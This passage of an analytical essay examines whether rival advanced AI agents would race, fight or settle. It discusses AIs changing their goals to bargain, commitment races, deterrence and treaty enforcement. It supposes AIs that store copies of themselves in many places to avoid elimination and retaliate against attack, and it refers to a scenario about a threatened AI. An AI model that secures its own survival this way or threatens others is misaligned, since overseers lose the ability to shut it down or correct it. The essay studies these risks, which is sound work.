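The scenario illustrates how a threatened AI might behave, but it isn't evidence that one would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, comments that events seem a bit too fast and too optimistic. The main author found it hard to predict whether the deal would hold, and wrote that it does largely because that was easier to model.

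### What could remove the hurry

Even rivals that aren't copies of each other could stop competing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might change its goal to bargain and cooperate better. An agent that wants telescopes and one that wants microscopes could both adopt the goal of spending 60% of their joint resources on telescopes and 40% on microscopes. After that, neither would lose anything if the other got ahead. But each would have to check that the other had changed its goal and that no copy with the old goal was hidden. Miller and colleagues add that an AI might change its goal to make its threats more believable, which could make a fight more likely.

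Bargaining can become a race too. If one agent irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 80%, the other does best to accept 20%. Each therefore wants to commit first, and if both demand 80% before hearing from the other, they fight. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that superintelligent agents could avoid this, but an April 2025 update reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding might help, because both sides could withdraw demands that clash. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues more generally that even very capable AIs might fail to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off.

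Deterrence works better if a surprise attack can't destroy the victim. An AI can store copies of itself in many places, so it may be much harder to eliminate than a person. If these copies can still retaliate, attacking first gains less, which leaves more room for a deal. But Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if permanent deterrence would use more resources than removing the threat. Suppose guarding against a rival uses 3 units of resources a year and a war uses 100 units once. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, guarding forever is equivalent to giving up 30 units today, so the agent prefers deterrence. At 0.99, it is equivalent to giving up 300, so a more patient agent would rather fight.

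The rising side can also reassure the other by limiting its own future power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives the examples of states that create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. An AI developer could similarly accept a limit on its computing power. Being open about its progress is a smaller step. OpenAI published its pretraining results in November 2026. It acknowledged that the results would help competitors judge its position, but considered shared safety measures and future efforts to pace development more important.

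*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* is more optimistic, arguing that powerful agents with different goals usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other. Some of its examples come from nature, where rivals have often had a long time to adapt to each other. Those examples are weaker evidence about rivals whose relative strength changes several-fold in a month.

Copies and successors that share an agent's goal aren't rivals, unless the agent wants to be the one that achieves it. If a successor would achieve 95% of what the older agent wants, the older agent loses 5% of what it wants by being overtaken, which may not be worth a fight.

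### Race or settlement?

A prize that can't be divided doesn't by itself force a race. The agents that want the mountaintop could draw lots for it, which would spare both the effort of hurrying. Powell makes the same point about states fighting over something indivisible. Both sides would still prefer some deal to a fight, provided the loser keeps its word. Whether rivals settle therefore depends on whether they can enforce an agreement, how much the loser keeps, and how much either side could gain by breaking the agreement before the other can respond.

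Enforcement also has to be fast enough to keep up with changes in power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a new AI enforces the treaty, but it needs special chips that take nearly a year to make. At the recent pace of progress, a developer that secretly carried on for that year would increase its time horizon about tenfold. At ten times that pace, it would do so in about five weeks. The countries therefore begin by switching off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, a step inspectors can verify without waiting for the new chips.
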